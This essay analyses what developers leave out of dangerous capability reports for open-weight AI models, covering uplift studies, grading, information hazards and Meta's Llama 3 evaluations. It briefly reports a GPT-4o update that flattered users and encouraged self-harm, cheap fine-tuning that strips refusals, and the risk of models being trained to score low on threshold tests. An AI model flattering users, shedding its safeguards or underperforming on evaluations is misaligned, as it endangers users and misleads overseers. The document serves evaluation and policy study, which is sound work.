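# Withheld evidence in dangerous capability reports for open-weight AI models

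## What does a dangerous capability report contain, and what can it leave out?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before publishing one, a developer may test whether it could help somebody carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Researchers call such tests dangerous capability evaluations. Developers write up the results in a document that may be called a model card, system card or technical report. Here, "model report" means any such document.

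A developer may report a reassuring conclusion about its model while withholding part of the evidence. How much it publishes doesn't determine whether the conclusion is true, but readers who see only the conclusion have to trust both the tests and the developer's interpretation of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that model reports frequently omit basic details of their methods.

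Omissions are also hard to notice because these documents have no common form. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and counted 947 different section names. Many developers follow a model card template from 2019. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that this template includes ethical considerations but has no dedicated place for safety tests.

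### Why a release cannot be undone

Hosting sites can take down an open-weight model, which deters casual users. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere, so the model can't be fully recalled, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

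Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests and close abusive accounts, but someone running the weights on a private machine can leave the filters off. Refusals are a little harder to remove because they are trained into the weights, but further training (fine-tuning) can still undo them. According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance confirmed by independent attacks lasts several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and even an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one competent team can remove the safeguards and repost the model, so other attackers don't need the skill to do it themselves.

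### From threat model to release decision

The argument in a model report starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, by what means, and which of the model's abilities would help them. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a small group with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science training wants to make a dangerous pathogen but lacks the hands-on laboratory skills.

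Based on that threat model, the developer gives the model short descriptions of virology experiments and asks it multiple-choice troubleshooting questions. Readers need a comparison to interpret a score of, say, 55%. In the invented case, science undergraduates score 60%, and the developer has registered in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. At 60% or above, the developer would have to test further. Failing the test is much more informative than passing it, because multiple-choice questions are easier than guiding someone through real laboratory work.

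The next link is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires extra safeguards or bars release. It is separate from the 60% cut-off. A policy might set the threshold at "gives meaningful help to a novice making a biological weapon", which no single test measures. Someone has to judge from a few test scores whether the model has reached it, and the release decision depends on that judgement.

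Some developers compare their model with other models instead of with people, reasoning that a release adds little danger if equally capable systems are already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the added danger "marginal risk" and warns that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases. A report that shows only that a model is no more dangerous than its rivals leaves out how dangerous the rivals are.

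### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence in model reports takes one of four forms. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. For example, in the report on its o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a public benchmark on laboratory protocols, but made it harder by replacing the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely to see whether it gives harmful help. For example, a virologist might spend two days asking about a stalled experiment and note each answer that would have saved a beginner a week. The result is more a judgement than a number, and it depends heavily on who the specialist is.

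An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic's Claude 4 report describes a controlled trial of how much AI assistance helped with acquiring and planning biological weapons. Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help an attacker, but researchers can't recruit terrorists, and for safety they may have participants make a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent. A trial lasting days may also miss what a novice could learn in months.

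A developer can also let outsiders assess the model. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, says it gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the full weights. This account comes from the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

### How a score gets made

Marking open-ended answers requires a rubric, a written list of what earns points (for example, one point for each correctly described step of a protocol). A rubric that rejects otherwise correct answers because of their units will understate a model's ability, and one that is too loose will reward guessing. Because specialists are slow and expensive, developers often use an autograder, a language model that applies the rubric. Researchers have found autograders that favour answers from models of their own family. The usual remedy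 is to have human specialists mark a sample of the same answers and to publish how closely their marks agree with the autograder's.

The expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test, can change the conclusion just as much. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, fifteen experts average 62% overall, but the microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens. A model that scored 65% on those questions would be "above expert level" by the first figure and below it by the second. Experts who are rushed, or paid too little to try hard, will score low and make the model look more capable than it is.

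Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through methods such as better prompts, software tools, more computing time, or several attempts with only the best one counted. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example in which one model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra tooling, longer limits and the best of five tries. If the cut-off were 60%, the developer would rule the danger out on the first score but have to investigate it on the second. Removing a model's refusals is part of elicitation, though it can backfire. On two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards outscored the version without them, possibly because the training that removed the refusals had also damaged the model. A low score from an "unsafeguarded" model is therefore weak evidence unless the developer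 explains how it made that model and how hard it tried to elicit good answers.

### One sentence, link by link

Suppose a developer writes, "Experts found no significant uplift." The sentence is invented, but real summaries can be this short, and almost every word in it can be read in more than one way.

| Link in the chain | What the sentence leaves open | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
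| Threat model | Uplift for whom, and towards what? | The type of attacker, the kind of attack, and the step the model might make easier |
| Test | A plan on paper, or work at the bench? | The task, the time allowed, and which safeguards were active |
| Score | Did the experts take the test, mark it, or just chat with the model? | The rubric, the number of markers, and whether they knew which answers had AI help |
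| Comparison | Against internet search, or an older model? | The size and make-up of each group, with both results and their margins of error |
| Threshold | How much uplift would have counted? | The figure, and whether the developer fixed it beforehand |
| Release decision | Was this the version that went public? | The version tested, the weight this result carried, and any dissent among the staff |

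"Significant" is the word most likely to mislead, because it ordinarily means large, while in statistics it means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference of that size. In a trial with ten people in each group, two might succeed without the model and five with it. That is a rise from 20% to 50%, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.35, far above the customary limit of 0.05. The developer could truthfully report no significant uplift. However, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 70, so the trial shows very little and doesn't establish that the model is harmless. The 30-point rise is also the size of novice uplift that McCaslin and colleagues, in a sample text, list among the signs that would raise a model's risk rating. Readers could quickly work all this out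 from the two counts, but not from the statement "no significant uplift" alone.

### Five kinds of gap

Evidence can be missing from a model report in several ways, and they leave the reader in quite different positions.

The mildest form of withholding is a marked redaction. For example, a developer prints a test question with the pathogen's name blacked out and notes that it has cut about 600 words of laboratory steps from the answer. Readers can still tell what kind of question it was and how much detail the model gave, and they know which missing passages to ask about. Some of these cuts are clearly sensible, since the missing words could help an attacker.

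In an unmarked omission, the developer has a detail or result but gives no sign of it, so readers don't know to ask about it. The developer may have altered a public benchmark without properly explaining the change, or tested an earlier version of the model and reported only the later version's results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposed template, lists this as a "file-drawer" risk, named after the drawer where unwelcome results end up.

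A summary without data states the finding but leaves out the figures. Examples include "Experts found no significant uplift" and a claim that a model scored "above human average" with no explanation of which humans. The reader knows which way the evidence is supposed to point but can't tell how strongly.

A developer may also name a test, explain its method and perhaps give a score, while keeping the questions, the rubric and the model's answers private. This tells readers more than a summary would, because they can at least judge whether the method suits the threat. But they have to take the developer's word on whether the questions were hard and the marking fair. Even the example text that McCaslin and colleagues offer as good practice includes a similar case, in which internal tests of twelve threat scenarios, too sensitive to report in detail, "confirmed" that the higher risk rating was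 not warranted.

Finally, the developer may never have run the test, in which case there are no results to disclose. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a result that was left out without notice. Casper and colleagues faced this problem when they searched the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 for tests of what happens after someone deliberately tampers with the model. They found such tests only for gpt-oss. They recorded "no mention" for the other nine, and cautioned that this does not imply the developer did nothing. A one-line statement ("we did not test this") would remove the ambiguity with almost no effort, and the only useful thing an attacker would learn from it is that the question is open.

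### What open weights change

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer releasing a model's weights has to estimate what a well-resourced outsider could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. Assessing the product with its filters and refusals in place makes some sense for a hosted model, but they consider it the wrong approach once the weights are public. They also argue that the developer should set a lower threshold of measured ability for treating the model as dangerous than it would for a hosted system. On the other side, they count the fact that defenders get the model too. Still, it is hard to see how tests on the unmodified model alone could support a claim about release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate what an outsider could achieve by training the model to be as harmful as it could manage, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning.

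The developer also has to forecast how capable the model could become, because users keep finding ways to improve a model after release and nobody can withdraw the weights when they do. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask for a forecast covering the next 12 to 24 months for an open model, compared with three to six months for a hosted one. A report that covers only the model's abilities on release day leaves out the period in which misuse would happen.

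Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims in ways that hosted models rarely allow. Anyone with the skill and computing power can download the model, remove its refusals, rerun public benchmarks and compare the results with the developer's. They can also run tests that the developer never ran. But they can't recover private test questions or find out how participants did in an unpublished uplift trial, and any alarming results will come after other people have already downloaded the weights.

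## When is withholding a result justified?

Developers who withhold test results for safety reasons rely on the concept of an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A pathogen's genetic sequence is one example. A general idea can also be hazardous if a capable reader could work out the details.

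An attention hazard is narrower and arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even if all the information about it is already public. Bostrom reasons that an attacker must search through countless ways to do harm, and a credible hint about where to look shortens that search. In a model report, a working laboratory protocol would be an information hazard, while a sentence naming the one step of an attack at which the model beat every specialist would be an attention hazard, even without a protocol.

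Almost any discussion of a danger draws some attention to it, so developers can stretch this second idea to cover many results. Bostrom doesn't think a hazard alone justifies secrecy. He writes that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard didn't exist, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

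The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from March 2025, applies both ideas to biological testing. The Forum is an association of AI developers, and it describes the guidance as preliminary thinking across its member firms. It sorts information by who should see it:

- The public should get the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, full results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations, including its statistical power. For a benchmark, developers should also print one example question, with any hazardous parts blacked out.
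- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, can also see the full threat model, the detailed methods and analysis, and a general account of how the developer enhanced the model for testing.
- Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets should stay with the few parties who need them, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency.

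By default, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard, and how widely to share it can depend on the result. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. Developers of open-weight models often claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer makes this claim, partly because outsiders need to check it.

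Parts of the Forum's guidance fit open-weight models badly. The Forum would keep a vulnerability private until the developer fixes it, or for a set period such as 12 months. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, which leaves only the time limit. The Forum would also keep the methods of uplift studies, which provide the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, within trusted networks or fully private.

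The Forum also groups different reasons together when it says training data should stay private because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards". If a developer cites this guidance, readers can't tell whether the data is dangerous, valuable or both.

### Other reasons that look the same on the page

A developer may keep test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. A model that has already seen the questions, or close copies of them, can score well from memory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that this contamination can inflate a model's apparent ability. This is a good reason to withhold even harmless questions and their answer key, but it can't justify withholding the score. The questions also don't always have to be kept from everyone. The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark on laboratory troubleshooting built by the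 biosecurity group SecureBio. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field can get the 322-question dataset.

Commercial secrecy protects a company from its rivals. Bostrom lists it separately, as an "intellectual property hazard". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also separates the intellectual property risk of giving evaluators training data from the security risk. The two reasons exclude different people. A company worried about misuse could show its data to a rival's biosecurity team, whereas one worried about competition would rather show it to a university virologist who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

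A contract with a test supplier, a promise to participants or a law may require confidentiality. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which US export controls cover the knowledge in a test. To recruit human experts for a baseline, the developer would have to confirm that each one counts as a "US person" and wait 6 to 12 months for approvals, so it reports no human baseline. Legal reasons should be the easiest to explain, since the developer can usually name the rule or the type of contract. Readers can then ask whether a rule that covers the test questions also covers the average score.

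A developer could write "we have omitted some details for safety reasons" whichever of these reasons applied. Giving a reason for each missing item would be more helpful, because only the hazard reason depends on what an attacker could do with the item.

### The argument for withholding

The hazard reason rests on four premises:

1. The detail would help an attacker.
2. It is not already available to the attacker.
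3. Withholding it keeps it from the attacker.
4. The protection outweighs the loss of scrutiny.

If any of these fails, so does the argument. Each is a matter of degree, and publishing a model's weights affects all of them.

#### Would the detail help?

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) compares a biological attack to a puzzle. A piece of information is more hazardous when it is hard to find and few other pieces are missing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) adds that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. For a group of amateurs with some laboratory training, a correct answer about why an experiment keeps failing might be a missing piece. Publishing the model's average score on 400 such questions would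 not give them any of the pieces.

Saying that a model gives no serious help is in some tension with saying that its answers are too dangerous to publish. Both can be true, because specialists may have put hazardous details into the questions, or the model may have given one excellent answer among hundreds of poor ones. Still, the more confident a developer is that its model is harmless, the less reason it should have to withhold the model's answers.

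#### Can attackers already get it?

Once a model's weights are public, there is a good reason not to withhold its ordinary answers or its scores on public benchmarks, since anyone with the right hardware, including an attacker, can run the model and reproduce them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to the malicious capabilities that existing technology already provides. If availability elsewhere counts in favour of releasing a model, it should also count in favour of releasing evidence that people can easily regenerate from the model.

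A developer's evidence often contains work that isn't in the weights. An attacker can learn from a failure analysis where the model goes wrong and which tool or prompt corrects it. Someone fine-tuning the model can use a set of questions with a rubric to check whether the training is working. A novice who had the model write twenty protocols might not know which one to trust, but a specialist's marks would show them.

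A training recipe also saves trial and error. Suppose an attacker has twenty plausible mixtures of training data, only one of which works, and needs three days to train and test each. Trying them in random order would take about a month on average, while an attacker with the recipe would need three days. OpenAI published its malicious fine-tuning method only in outline, which makes sense if the full recipe would have saved attackers this kind of work.

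How much a recipe helps attackers depends on what it does. Removing a model's refusals is already quick and cheap, so instructions for doing it add little. Instructions for making the model much better at laboratory troubleshooting could add more. The benefit also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if there are only a few and they are highly skilled, they probably know the easy discoveries already or will make them soon. If there are many unskilled attackers, some would never make even an easy discovery themselves.

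Developers sometimes also argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision because everyone in a field can make it. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

#### Does withholding keep it from them?

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of its larger GPT-2 models because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated and published a version, partly to show that withholding the weights was futile. They needed time and skill, so OpenAI's decision may have delayed some people. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, a developer of an open-weight model has already published its weights, but it can still protect private questions, rubrics, transcripts from uplift studies and any harmful version of the model that it trained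 only for testing.

Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. Bostrom warns that an attacker who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may conclude that the information is valuable. Lewis and colleagues cite al-Qaeda, which began its bioterrorism programme because of American concern about the threat. A developer can disclose a gap without showing attackers where to look by writing "we have omitted two of nine topics" instead of naming the pathogen whose results it withheld.

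#### Is the protection worth the loss of scrutiny?

Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013 in which secrecy made a result harder to check. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. They asked to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. Withholding the sequence severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their findings contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

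In that case the unchecked claim made the toxin look more dangerous than it was. An unchecked claim that an open-weight model is safe could instead understate the danger, and the developer could not withdraw the model after somebody found the mistake. That is a strong reason to let others examine the evidence before release.

Openness doesn't always help defenders. It often works for software flaws because the maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses have no vaccine. Publishing the details of a model's weakness does less good if nobody can patch the model or counter the attack. Other developers might still learn from the details and delay a similar release, but they could be told privately.

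Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but that it also makes information that clarifies the hazard very valuable. Dangerous capability evaluations exist to provide that information. Less is lost by withholding material if an independent party can see it and publish an attestation of what it found. Even then, the case for withholding a rubric may be much stronger than for withholding a participant count.

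### Which items are hazardous, and which help readers?

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the four premises. They apply to a biological test of an open-weight model. Most of the hazard ratings would be lower for a harmless topic.

| Item | Hazard if published | Value for checking | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question text | Low to high | High | Shows whether the test fits the threat, but may contain dangerous details. One redacted example often helps a lot. |
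| Rubric | Often high | High | Shows whether the marking was fair, but may amount to a list of correct steps. |
| Model answers | Medium to high | High | Anyone can generate ordinary answers from the weights, but not the specialists' marks or the answers of an unreleased harmful version. |
| Training data | Often high | Medium | Helps explain how hard the developer tried, but may teach another model the same skill. |
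| Total score | Low | High with a baseline | Shows how well the model did without showing how to do the task. |
| Number of questions | Very low | High | Determines how precise the score can be. |
| Participant numbers | Very low | High | Show whether an uplift study could have detected a meaningful effect. |
| Grader agreement | Very low | Medium to high | Shows how much the score depends on who did the marking. |
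| Threshold | Usually low | High | Shows what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. |

### Can developers publish the last five?

Developers can usually publish the number of questions in a test, which makes their conclusions much easier to check. In the earlier example of a test with a 60% cut-off, suppose a model scores 55% and the developer rules the danger out. With 40 questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval would run from 40% to 70%, so the model's true ability could easily be above the cut-off and the developer's conclusion would be weak. With 400 questions, the interval would run from 50% to just under 60%, and the conclusion would be reasonable. Knowing the number of questions would not help an attacker.

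Publishing grader agreement is just as harmless. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, three specialists mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They disagree on 23% of the questions and exclude 7% of the responses. Readers who saw these figures would know to ask which responses were excluded, since a few unusually good ones might be the most worrying part of the test. If those responses were dangerous, the developer could reply privately. Participant numbers are also safe to publish, provided that the group isn't so small or specialised that readers could identify its members.

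Some developers already publish scores in sensitive areas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with twelve named open models, using three full runs of each automated benchmark. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), written for an open release, gives confidence intervals and concludes that the model performs at or below the level of similar open models in chemistry and biology. It also warns that its intervals combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from variation in the model's answers between runs. More runs would reduce only the second kind, which is another reason to state the number of questions.

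#### Scores as advertising

Published scores could help an attacker choose among free models, because a comparison table comes close to showing which is best at dangerous biology. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and lack adequate safeguards. But it accepts naming a model that is already public, because this gives outside security experts a chance to reduce the risk.

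This worry is most serious for results broken down by topic, since attackers could use them to choose a model for each part of an attack. They would learn less from a total score, and anyone can rank open models by running public benchmarks. Few attackers would choose a model because its report shows a low score, though they might choose a rival that the report uses to show that the new model is relatively safe. A developer could avoid much of this problem by publishing the total and the human baseline while keeping the topic scores private.

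*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* claims that sharing evaluation results significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI. But the downside it considers is extra investment in AI, so it gives only limited support for publishing results that might help a terrorist.

#### Thresholds as targets

A developer that knows a model must score below 60% could stop looking for better prompts once the model scores 58%, or train it to do badly on that test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a lower score on WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, doesn't show that the model has completely lost the underlying ability. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning from another industry.

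Hiding a threshold from the public doesn't stop a developer from training towards it if the developer chose the threshold itself. It also allows a simpler kind of cheating, since the developer can change the threshold after seeing the score. Secrecy makes more sense when a government or another outside tester sets the threshold and doesn't want companies to train towards it.

A developer can prevent that by giving the threshold to an outsider before testing, then publishing it with the results. In another sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer shares its conditions for a higher risk rating with British and American government institutes in advance. The published version can leave out any pathogen or attack step that would be hazardous to reveal.

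Sixteen AI companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line from the commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The public can't assess whether a threshold has been breached from a score alone.

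## What did Llama 3's uplift studies show, and what was not published?

In July 2024 Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), includes an uplift study on planning chemical and biological attacks. Meta found "no significant uplift" and judged the risk of releasing the models to be low. It described the method in some detail but published hardly any of the results.

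Llama 3's result is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable. In a 2026 study, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that novices using newer models consistently did better on computer-based biology tasks than a group limited to internet search. On several benchmarks, the novices using these models also beat trained experts. Llama 3's result is still a good example of a null result that readers can't check.

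### How the study worked

Participants worked in teams of two and had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations.

Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams had the internet and Llama 3, which could search the web, read PDFs, run calculations in Python and Wolfram Alpha, and search hundreds of relevant scientific papers supplied by Meta. These tools are a strength of the study, since testing the model without them would probably have understated what a determined user could get from it.

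Each plan covered four stages of an attack: acquiring the agent, producing it, weaponizing it and delivering it. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored every stage on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. They reconciled their scores through a Delphi process, in which experts usually score separately, see a summary of the group's views and then revise their own. Meta then combined each plan's stage scores into one total.

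Meta found no significant uplift when it compared all the teams that had Llama 3 with the control teams. It also found none when it analyzed the 70-billion and 405-billion parameter models separately, or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. After checking the results with specialists, Meta concluded that there was "a low risk that release of Llama 3 models will increase ecosystem risk" from chemical or biological attacks. It doesn't define "ecosystem risk", but the phrase appears to mean the overall danger in the world, given the tools attackers already have.

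The study tested planning and required no laboratory work, so even a very precise result would have shown only whether Llama 3 improves a written plan.

### What Meta left out

| Item | What Meta published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Participant numbers | Two people per team, at two skill levels | The number of people, the number of teams, and how many teams were in each arm |
| Scores by arm | The four stages and the fact that Meta pooled them | Any score for either arm, in total or by stage |
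| Effect size | "No significant uplift" | The size of the difference, and whether it favoured the teams with Llama 3 |
| Interval | Nothing | The margin of error, the spread of scores, the statistical test and its p-value |
| Grader agreement | A Delphi process | The number of graders, how far they disagreed, and whether they knew which plans had AI help |
| Rubric | Examples of what the graders measured | The scale, the marking criteria and the weight of each measure |

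Meta gives no reason for any of these six omissions. Elsewhere in the paper, it does explain that it withheld the names of competing models from its general safety results because the benchmarks are internal and outsiders can't reproduce the scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* suggests that developers' biological tests may be opaque partly to reduce information hazards, but that this is unlikely to be the only reason. That is a guess about the field in general and doesn't establish Meta's reasons.

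A full rubric could have helped an attacker. The other five items are numbers that describe the experiment, and publishing those is usually harmless.

A checklist by McCaslin and colleagues asks for the graders' backgrounds, their level of agreement, and measures of uncertainty. It would be unfair to fault Meta for not following it, because McCaslin and colleagues published it a year after Meta's report and wrote it mainly for benchmarks. But they also cite CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines for clinical trials. By 2024 those guidelines were well established, and it was already normal in medicine to report the size of each group and the uncertainty of the result.

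Meta also doesn't say which version of Llama 3 the teams used, so readers can't tell whether the model refused some of the teams' questions. The Center for AI Policy, which was campaigning for AI licensing laws, criticised Meta on this point in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), published three days after the release. It wrote that as far as it could tell, Meta had tested only the safest version, and noted that earlier researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200.

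The Center overgeneralized, because Meta used a version without safety training in at least one cyber test. But its question about the chemical and biological study is still unanswered. If the teams had the version with refusals, the study measured how much Llama 3 helps people who leave its safeguards in place, and they aren't the people who matter most after an open release.

### How much more did Meta publish about cyber attacks?

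Meta ran a second uplift study, on hacking, and published more about it, including how many people took part. The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. They first attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta reported no significant gain for either group. The main paper does not give completion rates.

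The companion paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), warns that success rates varied widely between participants and that other factors could have affected the comparison, so the study could detect only large effects. It also reports "marginal benefits for novices", which the main paper doesn't mention. The order of the stages may have skewed the results. Everyone worked without the model first, so gains from practice could have looked like uplift, and a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden real uplift.

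Given that warning, the result means only that the study found no large effect, which is probably the most that 62 people and two challenges could support. It doesn't show that there was no effect. The chemical and biological study comes with no such warning, and it may have been better designed or may have had the same weakness.

In the same paper, Wan and colleagues describe a test of whether Llama 3 could write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into compromising their own security. They publish the five-point rubric and the human graders' average scores, which were 2.62 for Llama 3 405B and 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. They also report that four people graded ten cases each without knowing which model had produced them. The human scores correlated strongly with an autograder's (0.89), though the sample was small. This was also the test that used Llama 3 without its safety training.

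For phishing, Meta published a rubric, scores and a measure of how well two grading methods agreed, but it published none of these for chemical and biological weapons.

### Why "no significant uplift" needs numbers

Suppose that a study like Meta's had 15 teams with the model and 15 without, that graders marked the plans out of ten, and that scores in each arm had a standard deviation of 2 points. (All these figures are invented.) The margin of error for the difference between the two averages is roughly:

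1.96 × 2 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 1.4 points

If the teams with the model scored 0.5 points higher on average, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.9 to 1.9. Because that interval includes zero, the developer could correctly report no significant uplift. But the model's true effect could still plausibly be anything from making plans slightly worse to adding nearly two points out of ten.

A study of this size would usually miss a moderate effect. If the model truly added one point, about three out of four such studies would report "no significant uplift." If the true gain were two points, nearly 80% would find a significant difference.

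Adding teams would narrow the interval slowly, because halving the margin takes four times as many teams. The margin would be about 0.7 points with 60 teams in each arm and about 0.5 with 120. A study with 120 teams in each arm and an observed difference of zero would be strong evidence against any gain of more than half a point. If Meta's study was similar, publishing the numbers would have made its case much stronger.

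A null result can support a claim of safety if the developer decides beforehand how large a gain would matter and then shows that the whole interval lies below that size. In the example, the developer could rule out a gain of 2.5 points but not a gain of one. Meta tested whether Llama 3 could "meaningfully" improve attackers' planning, but gives no figure for a meaningful improvement. In its later Frontier AI Framework, Meta defines its moderate and high risk thresholds by how much uplift a model provides. Knowing only whether an effect was significant isn't enough to tell which side of such a threshold a model is on.

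#### Details that change the margin

Reporting the number of participants without the number of teams can make a study sound bigger than it was. In the example, there are 60 people but only 30 plans, and the margin of error depends on the number of plans.

Inconsistent grading also makes a null result more likely. If the plans' true scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and inconsistent grading added random error with a standard deviation of 1.3, the graded scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 (the square root of 1.5² + 1.3²). Perfectly consistent grading would then reduce the margin from 1.4 to 1.1. Readers therefore need to know how much Meta's graders disagreed, preferably as measured before the Delphi process, which is meant to bring scores together.

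Pooling the four stages could hide a large gain in one of them. If the total is a simple average, a model that adds two points at the production stage and nothing elsewhere raises the total by only 0.5, which is the difference in the example. A team that already has a good plan for everything except production might need help only with that stage.

Meta's subgroup results add less reassurance than they seem to. Splitting the example by type of weapon leaves seven or eight teams in each arm and widens the margin to about two points. If the full sample shows no significant effect, its halves usually won't either, because they are smaller. Meta doesn't list a separate result for low-skill teams, although one of the main worries about open release is that a model could help amateurs catch up with trained people.

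Meta says it ran a preliminary study with a "robust power analysis" to make sure the sample was large enough. A power analysis estimates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Meta deserves some credit for doing one, since many small studies skip it. However, the number needed depends on the size of the effect the researchers hope to detect and on how much they expect scores to vary. A sample large enough to detect a three-point gain may be far too small to detect a one-point gain, and Meta doesn't say what size of gain its study was designed to detect.

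### A null result reported in full

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) also found no significant uplift, but it reported enough for readers to see how uncertain that result was.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a virus that doesn't cause disease. The main outcome was success at three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they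 came from.

The main outcome of the largest trial of its kind was whether people completed all three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result provides very little evidence about whether AI helped, because the interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

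Hong and colleagues admit this and explain what went wrong. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people in the internet group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

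Hong and colleagues did a careful power analysis with pilot simulations and still ended up with too few successes, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on Meta's power analysis. Readers know about the shortfall because Hong and colleagues' paper includes both the original assumptions and the final counts.

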